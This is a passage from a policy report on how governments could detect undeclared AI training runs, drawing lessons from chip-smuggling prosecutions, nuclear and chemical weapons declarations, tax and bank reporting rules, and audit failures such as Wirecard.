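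A single training run may end before a government finds the cluster. Suppose a government has an even chance of finding a secret cluster in any given year. During a two-month training run, its chance is only 11 per cent. If it can also detect traces of the 18 months of buying and building beforehand, the chance rises to 69 per cent. Records of purchases and construction are therefore especially valuable, even though they contain no information about training.

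### The objection from distributed training

The main objection to searching for clusters is that developers may be able to spread a frontier run over many sites that are each too small to register (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Rahman recommends several countermeasures and rates most of them for effectiveness and for their burden on everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
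|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programme | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

A chip registry would require owners to report when they acquired, transferred or retired a chip. Sellers and large owners, who already keep such records, would do most of the work. Location checks would have to wait for new chips and would not cover older ones.

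Requiring owners to register clusters by memory as well as speed would catch some that rules based only on speed miss. A proposed international agreement would have owners register any cluster faster than 16 H100s. Rahman would add slower clusters that have more memory than 16 H100s. Desktop research machines, single eight-chip servers and ordinary rendering farms fall well below both limits.

His "low" rating for the burden seems fair for most computer users but a little optimistic for universities. A department with three linked servers of eight H100s each would have to register. The speed threshold for registration is about 3,000 times lower than the one in the 2024 American proposal, so the register would probably grow from dozens of sites to thousands. A short annual form would keep the work for each owner small, but the regulator would need more staff to review the forms.

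Rahman's other recommendation is forensic accounting, in which investigators trace the money behind suspicious purchases. He compares it to catching people who split bank payments to stay below a reporting limit. He does not rate its burden, but it should be small for ordinary users if investigators audit only organisations they already suspect. He rejects limits on internet speed, which would affect everyone, and monitoring of internet traffic, which he thinks would be ineffective.

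Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that the problem is less pressing for now, because a few technology giants own most of the chips and a government could track their purchases wherever they installed them. Like Egan and Heim, the article proposes that cloud companies share information about large customers. It also argues that even distributed training would need data centres too big to keep secret. Rahman disagrees about the necessary size, but his estimates extrapolate well beyond published experiments, and he thinks the extra expense of distributed training currently deters developers.

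If he is right, satellite images and electricity records will become less useful. Chip records and whistleblowers should be less affected, because spreading a training run over many sites takes more chips and people than running it in one place.

### Foreign and military clusters

A national regulator can demand records only from people and companies under its country's law, so it can't compel foreign authorities to hand over permits or foreign power companies to hand over bills. It can still use satellite images, which don't require anyone's consent, and the sales records of chip companies in its own country.

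Mandatory reporting can also reach some foreign sites through the companies that operate them. Weijers, Veld and Baker collected data on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment, which the researchers use as a stand-in for computing capacity. An American rule that covered American companies' foreign subsidiaries might therefore reach about half of the capacity in those projects. They call this an initial estimate. An operator may also know little about chips that belong to its tenants, and the host country could forbid it to report.

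The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can also get around checks on the location of chips by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. A rule that covers developers wherever they train, like the one the US proposed in 2024 for American companies, makes this evasion illegal for domestic developers. But the regulator still has to learn of the run from a foreign provider that has no duty to report to it.

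Military clusters are harder to cover, even domestically. The EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The American proposal applied to individuals and organisations and did not clearly include government agencies. A civilian regulator might notice a military data centre in satellite images, or find chip deliveries to a defence ministry in a seller's records, but have no right to ask what the chips were used for.

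The ministry could at least tell an official with security clearance how many chips of each type it held, without saying where. The regulator could then subtract those chips from the remainder instead of searching for a private cluster that didn't exist.

When a foreign military uses chips made in its own country, other governments have no sales records to consult and have to rely on images and intelligence. Even after finding a site, outsiders can badly misjudge its size, as Epoch AI did with Huawei's site in Wuhu.

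## What export-control and weapons-treaty declarations have revealed

The search for missing chips works only if sales records name the real buyer. US export controls depend on the same kind of record, and smugglers with a great deal of money at stake have falsified it. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have a longer history, and governments hiding weapons programmes have sometimes filed declarations under them.

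### What an exporter declares, and who checks it

An American company usually has to file electronic export information with the government before its goods leave the country. The filing lists the exporter, the final recipient, the destination, type, quantity and value of the goods, and the number of any export licence. Exporting advanced AI chips to China requires a licence. The exporter is responsible for seeking it, according to a legal overview published by Mondaq.

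For sensitive goods, the exporter may also need an end-user statement, in which the buyer says who will use the goods, where and for what. The exporter's filing is then only as reliable as the buyer's statement. A server maker can report a sale to a company in Malaysia without knowing that the company will send the servers on to China.

Software rejects filings with missing or inconsistent entries, and customs officers can stop a shipment. BIS also checks some exports in person, in these steps:

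1. Specialists choose high-risk shipments from shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports.
2. An export control officer, usually based at an embassy or consulate, visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and what they are doing.
3. A specialist rates the result. "Favourable" means that the buyer complied, "unfavourable" that something was wrong, and "unverified" that the officer could not tell, perhaps because the buyer refused access.
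4. The specialist puts buyers with an unfavourable or unverified rating on a watch list, and opens an investigative lead on those rated unfavourable.

A compute regulator should copy the "unverified" rating. Without it, an inspector who was refused entry to a data centre would have to record either a violation or compliance without enough evidence for either.

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) compares 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024 with 1,786,369 exports there, or about one check for every 10,000 exports.

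That comparison is a little unfair, because the total includes ordinary goods that nobody needs to inspect. But if BIS chose at random, the chance that it would check at least one of a smuggler's 100 shipments would be about 1 per cent. BIS can do better by choosing well, though an earlier Commerce Department Office of Inspector General audit of controls on Russia and Belarus found weaknesses in how it picks high-risk shipments.

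BIS didn't always finish the checks it chose, either. Auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks for China and Hong Kong over five years were still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. BIS also had not put the buyers on its watch list after 13 completed checks with bad results. Managers learned of these problems from the auditors, partly because the bureau's software can't alert anyone to an overdue check.

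Even good records of export checks can't show how common violations are. In the State Department's programme for checking military exports, less than a third of the cases closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Officials concentrate on deals that already look risky, so this share can't be treated as the violation rate for all military exports. To estimate the overall rate of false filings, a compute regulator would have to choose some of its inspections at random.

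### Chips declared as adapter cards

In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas). The false descriptions of the goods included "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

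An automated check of the forms would not flag such a description. The scheme came to light through the goods. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China* reports that officers stopped a shipment in Atlanta in February 2025 and that an undercover agent was at a warehouse where workers relabelled chips. The money was also inconsistent with the paperwork, since Hao Global had received more than $50 million from China.

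The company had been inactive for ten years before it began buying chips, and it operated from a vacant office suite. A supplier could have discovered both facts by checking before it shipped anything. For a cloud provider, the equivalent warning would be an unknown company with no staff or products asking to rent 20,000 chips.

Penalties for false export papers vary widely. BIS's list of convictions for 2025 includes a man who filed false export information to help smuggle stolen vehicles and received six months of home confinement, two years of probation and a $4,000 fine. An individual who breaks the export controls themselves can go to prison for up to 20 years, and the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. A compute-reporting law could similarly set its maximum civil penalty at twice the cost of a hidden training run. For a $70 million run, that would be $140 million,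 compared with the $10,000 fine behind the 2024 American proposal.

### Dummy servers for the inspectors

In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed charges accusing three people of diverting servers to China. They did not charge the manufacturer, which is widely believed to be the American company Super Micro. One of the three, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial in November, and that the third defendant was still a fugitive.

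In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that false records presented it as the end user. They say a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China, and that at least $510 million worth went there within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

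Prosecutors say the group also set out thousands of dummy servers in place of the real ones, and that the manufacturer's auditors saw some of them during an August 2025 audit of the buyer. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels, then moved the labels to the dummies. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing this.

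The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what first aroused suspicion. But prosecutors also claim that the buyer had no capacity to store or use so many servers, which somebody could have discovered by comparing its orders with its floor space and electricity supply. The labels show that an inspector of AI clusters needs to do more than count boxes and read serial numbers. The inspector should choose machines at random and have the owner run a test program on each, which would be impossible with an empty casing.

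### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. US officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the company's imports at at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites.

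This applies the comparison of chips sold with chips declared to a single buyer. It leaves about 50,000 chips unexplained, but it doesn't show that they went to China. Some could have been in storage or on their way to a data centre. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send it US-controlled technology, and the government will probably refuse to grant one. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, quote the official reason as a "significant risk" that the listed companies were or would become involved in diversion. This does not establish that Megaspeed broke the law, and the Justice Department was still investigating. About two years had passed since the first suspicions, long enough for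 a dozen two-month training runs.

The government had begun to require more declarations four days before it listed Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send high-end AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient is a US-based company or its subsidiary. A false end user could go undetected in a licence application, just as it did in the earlier paperwork. Nvidia's new requirement may help more, because it makes some overseas cloud providers verify where their chips are after delivery (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

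### How many chips got past the declarations

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024. Epoch AI's newer estimate through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be enough for about 13 clusters at the 2024 American threshold and would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

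Epoch AI combined two estimates of smuggled compute. The first started with indictments and press investigations alleging the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI lowered this figure to account for allegations that might be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by each dealer's likely sales, which gave 700,000.

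The agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely heavily on press reports and may count some of the same chips. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up nearly nine tenths of the alleged diversion. If the missing Megaspeed chips were found in a warehouse, the total would fall by about 40 per cent.

The largest uncertainty is how much chip smuggling stays hidden. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter becomes known, partly because that is the rate for tax evasion, but its range runs from 10 to 80 per cent. If the known cases brought 200,000 H100-equivalents into China, the true total would be 250,000 at the highest rate and 2 million at the lowest. A compute regulator that had caught a few unreported training runs would have the same difficulty estimating how many it had missed.

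Better enforcement could narrow the range, but BIS had only $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls, while CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from just three reported deals. CNAS recommends that BIS require a notice whenever anyone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip. Investigators could then compare the record of each sale with that of the next.

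### Iraq, North Korea and the origin of "completeness"

Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem of correct but incomplete records decades earlier. Under a standard safeguards agreement, IAEA inspectors compare a state's declared nuclear material with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect any change between visits.

Iraq had such an agreement. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, and checked the declared reactor fuel there without finding any missing. They had little practical opportunity to inspect other buildings on the site.

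In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the International Atomic Energy Agency much wider access. Inspectors discovered that Iraq had been working at Tuwaitha, and at undeclared sites elsewhere, on ways to enrich uranium, which means increasing the share of the form that can fuel a bomb. In June they photographed lorries carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, and in July Iraq admitted to the programme. Iraq had also secretly separated a few grams of plutonium at Tuwaitha, some of it from uranium it had irradiated in a reactor under safeguards.

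In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, but inspectors' samples indicated several operations in different years. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so inspectors could use the amount of americium in a sample to work out when someone last purified the plutonium. North Korea then refused to let inspectors visit two sites that might have held waste from the undeclared operations.

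South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and announced in 1993 that it had built and then dismantled six nuclear weapons. It cooperated with inspectors, who used years of operating records from its enrichment plants to check whether the declared uranium matched what the plants could have produced. The equivalent for an AI cluster is to compare the computation used in the declared runs with the total the chips could have performed.

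These three cases led the agency to distinguish between the correctness and the completeness of a state's declaration, a distinction its Board reaffirmed in 1995. The existing agreements gave inspectors too few ways to look for undeclared activity, so in May 1997 the Board approved a model for an Additional Protocol that each state could sign.

A state with an Additional Protocol must declare its nuclear material and also fuel-cycle research that uses none, every building on a nuclear site, uranium mines, factories that make certain equipment such as centrifuge parts, and exports of that equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium.

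### South Korea's disclosure

South Korea's Additional Protocol entered into force in February 2004. That August, in connection with its first declaration under the protocol, the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. The agency reported to its Board that November that the experiments had produced about 0.2 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 10 per cent and a maximum of 77 per cent. Scientists had also separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s; a bomb requires kilograms of either material.

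The wider duty mattered because it covered the laser research programme in which the experiments had taken place. But the government also had good reason to think the agency would find out anyway. Inspectors had asked to visit the laser laboratories in 2002 and 2003, and South Korea had refused. Samples taken by inspectors in the late 1990s had also revealed traces of the plutonium work.

The IAEA Board called South Korea's failure to report its nuclear experiments a matter of serious concern, but it noted the small quantities of material and the country's cooperation, and did not refer the case to the Security Council. A compute regulator could encourage similar disclosure by giving developers a few months after a rule takes effect to report past runs without penalty. That would work best if developers believed that cloud records or chip sales could expose them later. However, the South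 Korean experiments stayed secret for four years in one case and more than 20 in the other, which is far too long for a rule meant to allow precautions during training.

### Chemical plants and their declarations

Chemicals resemble AI chips more closely than enriched uranium does, because factories handle huge quantities of chemicals for ordinary purposes. For example, thiodiglycol is used in some inks but can also be made into mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, therefore requires member states to declare civilian plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

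The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare plants that handle more than a set quantity of certain chemicals each year, and it often sets a higher threshold for routine inspections.

| Type of plant | Declared above | Open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Uses or makes thiodiglycol and similar ingredients of weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Makes phosgene and other chemicals with large civilian markets | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
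| Makes most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Compute rules could use two thresholds in the same way. Runs above a third of the main threshold would require the short notices suggested earlier, and only runs above the main threshold would be subject to inspection.

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections in 2019, a typical number before the pandemic. Roughly 5,000 plants were open to inspection, so on average a plant could expect a visit about once in 20 years, although inspectors went to the riskier ones more often. Inspectors can confirm that a declared plant is not making weapons, but these visits don't reveal plants that a state has not declared. To check for those, any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, probably in part because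 a wrong accusation is embarrassing and invites retaliation.

States also report their imports and exports of the listed chemicals, so the OPCW receives two figures for the same trade. The figures often disagree for routine reasons, such as different product codes or a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January. A chip register would produce many similar mismatches, and the regulator would need staff to separate the harmless ones from the few that mattered.

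### Syria's changing account

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The next month it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons agents and ingredients, along with 41 facilities at 23 sites. Foreign ships removed the last of the declared chemicals in June 2014, and their destruction ended in January 2016.

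The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to check whether Syria's declaration was accurate and complete. The team's samples contained traces of nerve-agent chemicals that Syria's account did not explain, and Syria responded to questions by offering new explanations and declaring more facilities. By mid-2021 it had amended the declaration 17 times. By 2025, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven.

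Evidence from outside the inspections also contradicted Syria's declaration. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible, which the government denied. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to cooperate, and in 2025 the OPCW said that more than 100 additional sites might have been connected with the chemical weapons programme.

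Syria's original declaration was badly incomplete, and inspectors with years of access could not complete it against the government's wishes. The declaration still led to the destruction of 1,300 tonnes of dangerous material. It also committed Syria to a specific account, so the government had to explain any trace that the account did not cover.

### What carries over to compute

A compute declaration can commit a developer in the same way. If a company has declared two runs and a cloud provider's records show a third, the company can't claim that it was never asked. The declaration has to be specific enough for an investigator to test, such as a list of every run, cluster and start date. Almost no evidence could contradict a statement like "We train large models at several sites."

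The regulator also needs evidence that the declarant doesn't control. In these cases, such evidence came from seized goods, bank transfers, samples, supplier records or intelligence. The Super Micro case shows that a site visit isn't necessarily independent, because an owner who knows the date can prepare for it.

Domestic compute regulators would have some advantages over treaty inspectors. A court can order a company to hand over records and send its managers to prison, which the IAEA can't do to a government. There are also far fewer places to visit. With the OPCW's 241 inspections a year, a regulator could make seven visits to each of the 34 sites that exceeded the cluster threshold in Epoch AI's June table. These advantages apply only to sites under the regulator's national jurisdiction, and they largely disappear between rival states.

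Chips are also harder to account for than uranium in other ways. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and few plants can produce uranium that enriched. Manufacturers make AI chips by the million and sell them to thousands of lawful buyers. Someone who diverts natural uranium still needs a large plant that is hard to build to enrich it, whereas smuggled chips need only power, cooling and a network to train a model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board therefore wants tighter supply-chain security to prevent theft or tampering before chips reach a monitored site.

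Training also leaves no physical trace comparable to the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors look for. Chips used for a two-month training run look the same afterward as chips that spent that time answering customers' questions. The evidence consists of job logs, saved copies of the model, electricity readings and billing records, and the operator can delete any of these that it holds. A reporting rule should therefore require cloud providers and electricity suppliers to keep their records for several years. Developers that own their clusters should have to send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of their logs every week during training.

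## What financial reporting has revealed

Tax authorities can estimate what share of all declarations is false because they audit random samples of taxpayers. Weapons inspectors have caught false declarations but can't make such an estimate. Financial regulators have also required one party to report on another for decades, as a compute regulator would require of cloud providers and chip sellers.

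### Income tax

An American employer reports each employee's pay to the Internal Revenue Service and withholds tax from it. A bank reports the interest it pays but usually withholds nothing. No third party reports most of what a self-employed plumber earns from households.

| Who else reports the income | Example | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| An employer that also withholds tax | Wages | 1% |
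| A third party that withholds nothing | Bank interest | 6% |
| Almost nobody | A plumber's earnings | 55% |

The percentages come from the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024). The IRS works them out in three steps:

1. Examiners check a random sample of tax returns, not just suspicious ones.
2. Statisticians correct for what the examiners missed. If some examiners regularly find more unreported income than their colleagues do on similar returns, the difference helps show how much the colleagues overlooked.
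3. The IRS divides the net misreported amount by the amount that taxpayers should have reported.

This is still the newest edition, but the audits behind it cover tax years 2014 to 2016. The IRS also projected a 2022 "tax gap" (tax owed but not paid voluntarily and on time) of $696 billion. The projection largely assumes that taxpayers still behaved as they had in 2014 to 2016, so it is not new evidence about their honesty. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that the IRS has delayed the update it planned for autumn 2025. EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reports that the 2022 estimate was still the latest on 17 November 2026.

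The contrast between 1 and 55 per cent doesn't prove that third-party reports make people honest, because a sole trader has to track many receipts and expenses and so has more chances to make mistakes as well as to cheat. A Danish experiment avoids part of this problem by comparing different kinds of income earned by the same people. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed audits of more than 40,000 taxpayers and found that evasion was close to zero on income that a third party had reported, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer had reported.

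Employers have a reason to report wages in full, because they deduct them from their taxable profits. A cloud provider has no such reason to report all of a developer's chip-hours to a compute regulator. But the developer normally wants to deduct its whole rental bill, and the provider has to declare the same payment as income. If the regulator could see the invoices, it would have a figure that neither company could easily change without also falsifying its tax records.

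Third-party reports work less well when they cover only part of a calculation. Ecuador's tax authority told companies that their declared revenue was lower than third parties had reported (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, *Dodging the Taxman*, 2017). Companies that corrected their returns declared more revenue, but they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so the government collected hardly any more tax.

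A developer could respond to cloud records in the same way, by accepting the provider's higher total and describing the whole difference as experiments. A reporting rule should therefore require developers to keep job logs for experiments as well as declared runs.

Missing and late tax returns account for $63 billion of the 2022 tax gap, compared with $539 billion for returns that understated the tax. However, the IRS can estimate missing returns only for individual income tax, self-employment tax and estate tax. It doesn't have reliable enough information to do the same for companies, so a compute regulator worried about developers that never file can take little reassurance from the smaller figure.

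Much of the tax gap may also come from mistakes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimates in *Tax Fraud* (2026) that fraud totals $116 billion to $304 billion a year. Even the top of that range is less than half of the tax gap, although the two estimates cover different years and may not cover the same activity. Clear rules for counting compute could prevent honest errors that heavier penalties would not.

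### Bank reports on cash and suspicious transactions

American banks, casinos and other financial businesses send two main kinds of report to the Treasury's FinCEN office. They have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not anything looks wrong. They also have to report transactions they suspect involve a crime, which requires judgement.

According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the office received 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity that year. The cash reports averaged about 59,000 a day.

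The volume is high partly because the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880, and adjusting the threshold would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014. Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* that the Treasury was still only considering an increase in July 2026. Inflation took 51 years to make the cash threshold about seven times too low, whereas at 4.6-fold growth a year, the largest training runs outgrow a compute threshold by the same factor in about 16 months.

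Customers can try to avoid a report by splitting their cash into smaller amounts, so in 1987 the Treasury required banks to add up each customer's transactions over a business day. The table shows what that rule covers and how a developer could use similar tactics to avoid a compute report.

| Cash deposits | Does the bank have to add them up? | Equivalent for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 at each of two branches of one bank on the same day | Yes, if it knows they are for the same person | Using two clusters that belong to one cloud provider |
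| $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday | No | Training in two stages, months apart |
| $6,000 at each of two banks on the same day | No | Renting from two cloud providers |

A separate law makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, and it can apply to all three cases. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. Because the crime is defined by the intent to avoid a report, the law can apply even to someone who earned the money legally. The IRS used to seize money from small businesses in such cases, until Congress restricted the practice in 2019.

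A compute law could similarly make it an offence to divide a training run among stages, companies or providers to avoid reporting it. That would help with evasion methods that the rule's drafters didn't foresee, including some forms of distributed training. But prosecutors would have to prove that the developer divided the run to avoid reporting, and developers often have ordinary reasons to use several providers, such as a shortage of chips. The division alone would not be strong evidence of intent, though an email telling engineers to keep every stage below 10²⁶ FLOP would be. The offence therefore can't replace a rule that automatically adds up compute across stages and providers.

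### How investigators use the bank reports

Law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4 per cent of the cash reports that financial businesses filed between 2014 and 2023, according to GAO's analysis of FinCEN's search system. This figure is imperfect because investigators can download thousands of reports without reading them, or read the main details on a results page without opening the report. Some agencies also search copies in their own systems. GAO combined the available data for 2023 and found that agencies opened less than 3 per cent of the previous decade's reports that year.

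In GAO's survey, 96 per cent of agencies used cash reports, and 91 per cent considered them important. Investigators mostly search them for the name of someone they already suspect. In the 2025 fiscal year, the main subject appeared in at least one bank filing in 88.6 per cent of the criminal investigations that the IRS opened, but only 11.7 per cent of the investigations started from a filing. FinCEN attributes 9.2 per cent of those that started from a filing to cash reports, or about 1 per cent of all the investigations. Suspicious activity reports started about ten times as many investigations as cash reports did.

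The cash rule may also help in a way these figures don't measure. Officials told GAO that criminals who try to avoid cash reports often behave in ways that are easier to notice. From 2019 to 2023, financial businesses reported more than 900,000 suspected cases of splitting transactions each year. A compute threshold could have the same effect if it led a developer to open accounts with five cloud providers and the providers reported such customers.

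GAO wants FinCEN to reduce the number of unused reports, for example by raising the threshold. That would also remove some reports relevant to investigations. Nearly half of the criminal investigations the IRS opened in the 2025 fiscal year had a main subject with a cash report for less than $20,000, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. This doesn't show that small reports are especially useful, since most cash reports are for small amounts. The case for a higher threshold is fairly strong, because 90 per cent of agencies told GAO that they could have used suspicious activity reports instead of cash reports, and 64 per cent could have done so just as efficiently.

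Exemptions have not reduced the number of reports much. Banks can stop reporting on some low-risk business customers, but larger banks told GAO that documenting an exemption costs more than filing the reports. A compute regulator that wants to exempt, say, a cluster used only for weather forecasting should make getting the exemption easier than filing a report.

FinCEN can send banks the names of people whom an agency reasonably suspects of money laundering or terrorism, and the banks search their records for them. It sent 6,883 names in the 2025 fiscal year and received 64,259 matches. A compute regulator could similarly send every cloud provider the names of a developer and the people who control it, and find accounts that no single provider would have considered suspicious.

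American law also lets banks share information with one another about suspected money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so, but only about 65,000 of the year's 4.8 million suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing. Merely allowing cloud providers to share information might achieve just as little, which strengthens the case for requiring them to report large customers to the regulator.

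Third parties that must report on their customers sometimes protect a profitable one instead. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of it on TD Bank. According to the US Justice Department, a money launderer's network gave TD employees gift cards, and the bank left his name off more than 500 cash reports. Cloud providers depend on a few very large customers, so a regulator should inspect the providers' reports as well as the developers'.

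### Offshore accounts and company owners

A tax authority can require banks in its own country to report, but people can move their money abroad. The Common Reporting Standard, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2014, deals with this as follows:

1. A bank establishes where each customer is resident for tax. If the customer is a company that mainly holds investments, the bank also has to identify the people who control it.
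2. Once a year, the bank reports the customer's name, tax number, balance and investment income to its own government.
3. That government automatically passes the information to the country where the customer lives, which can compare it with the customer's tax return.

The first exchanges took place in 2017, and more than 100 countries and territories now take part. In 2023 they exchanged information on more than 130 million accounts, which held about €12 trillion.

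The effect on hidden wealth appears to have been large. The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, estimates in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that households held offshore financial wealth equal to about 10 per cent of world GDP in 2013, most of it undeclared. A decade later they held about the same share, but only about a quarter of it escaped tax. Nobody can observe hidden wealth directly, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how many account holders and banks comply. Other measures against offshore evasion, including an American reporting law from 2010, also contributed to the decline.

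In *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard*, Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) measured foreigners' deposits in offshore centres, which are easier to observe, and found that the standard reduced them by 11.5 per cent. The two results are compatible because a customer can leave money offshore and start paying tax on it.

Some of the money seems to have moved to the United States, which has not joined the standard. Other owners bought property abroad, which the standard largely leaves out. Compute reporting would have similar gaps if developers could rent computing power in a country outside the system or use chips the rule didn't cover. An international compute standard could start with the countries that host most of the large clusters. Each cloud provider would report large foreign customers to its own government, which would pass the information to the customer's home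 country. That would make it harder for developers to hide a run by training abroad, unless the host country wanted to keep the run secret.

The United States tried to create a central register of the people who own or control companies. The filing requirement took effect in January 2024, and FinCEN gave six federal law enforcement agencies access as a pilot. In March 2025, an interim rule exempted domestic companies, which according to GAO made up about 99 per cent of the entities required to report. Three of the six agencies have since left the pilot.

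The exemption explains only part of the failure. Agency searches had already fallen sharply in October 2024, five months before the exemption, and FinCEN also blames lawsuits and changes to the programme. But once almost every American company was exempt, investigators had little reason to look for one in the database.

An American cloud provider therefore can't rely on a government register to find out who controls a new customer. It has to ask the customer and check the answer. The register also shows that a government can quickly remove most of a reporting system's coverage without repealing the law behind it. Congress could make this harder for compute reports by writing the threshold and the main exemptions into the law and letting the regulator change them only within set limits, but a badly chosen threshold would then be harder to correct.

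### What auditors check with outsiders

A company's managers prepare its annual accounts, and an outside auditor tests them. If the accounts include €100 million in a bank, the auditor normally writes to the bank and asks it to reply directly, so the company can't alter the reply. Auditors also write to customers who owe the company money, and watch staff count the stock in warehouses.

American auditors made it standard to inspect inventory and confirm debts with customers after a 1938 scandal at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company. The company's accounts listed about $20 million of inventory and customer debts that did not exist, which its auditors had missed because they checked only the paperwork.

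Eight decades later, EY failed to make a similar check as auditor of the German payments company Wirecard. Wirecard said that it earned much of its profit through partner companies in Asia and the Middle East, and that trustees held the proceeds in bank accounts. EY approved Wirecard's financial statements year after year. The Financial Times reported that for more than three years, EY did not ask a Singapore bank directly about up to €1 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold there, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard.

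The Financial Times had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015. In 2019 it published evidence from a whistleblower and internal documents. In response, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

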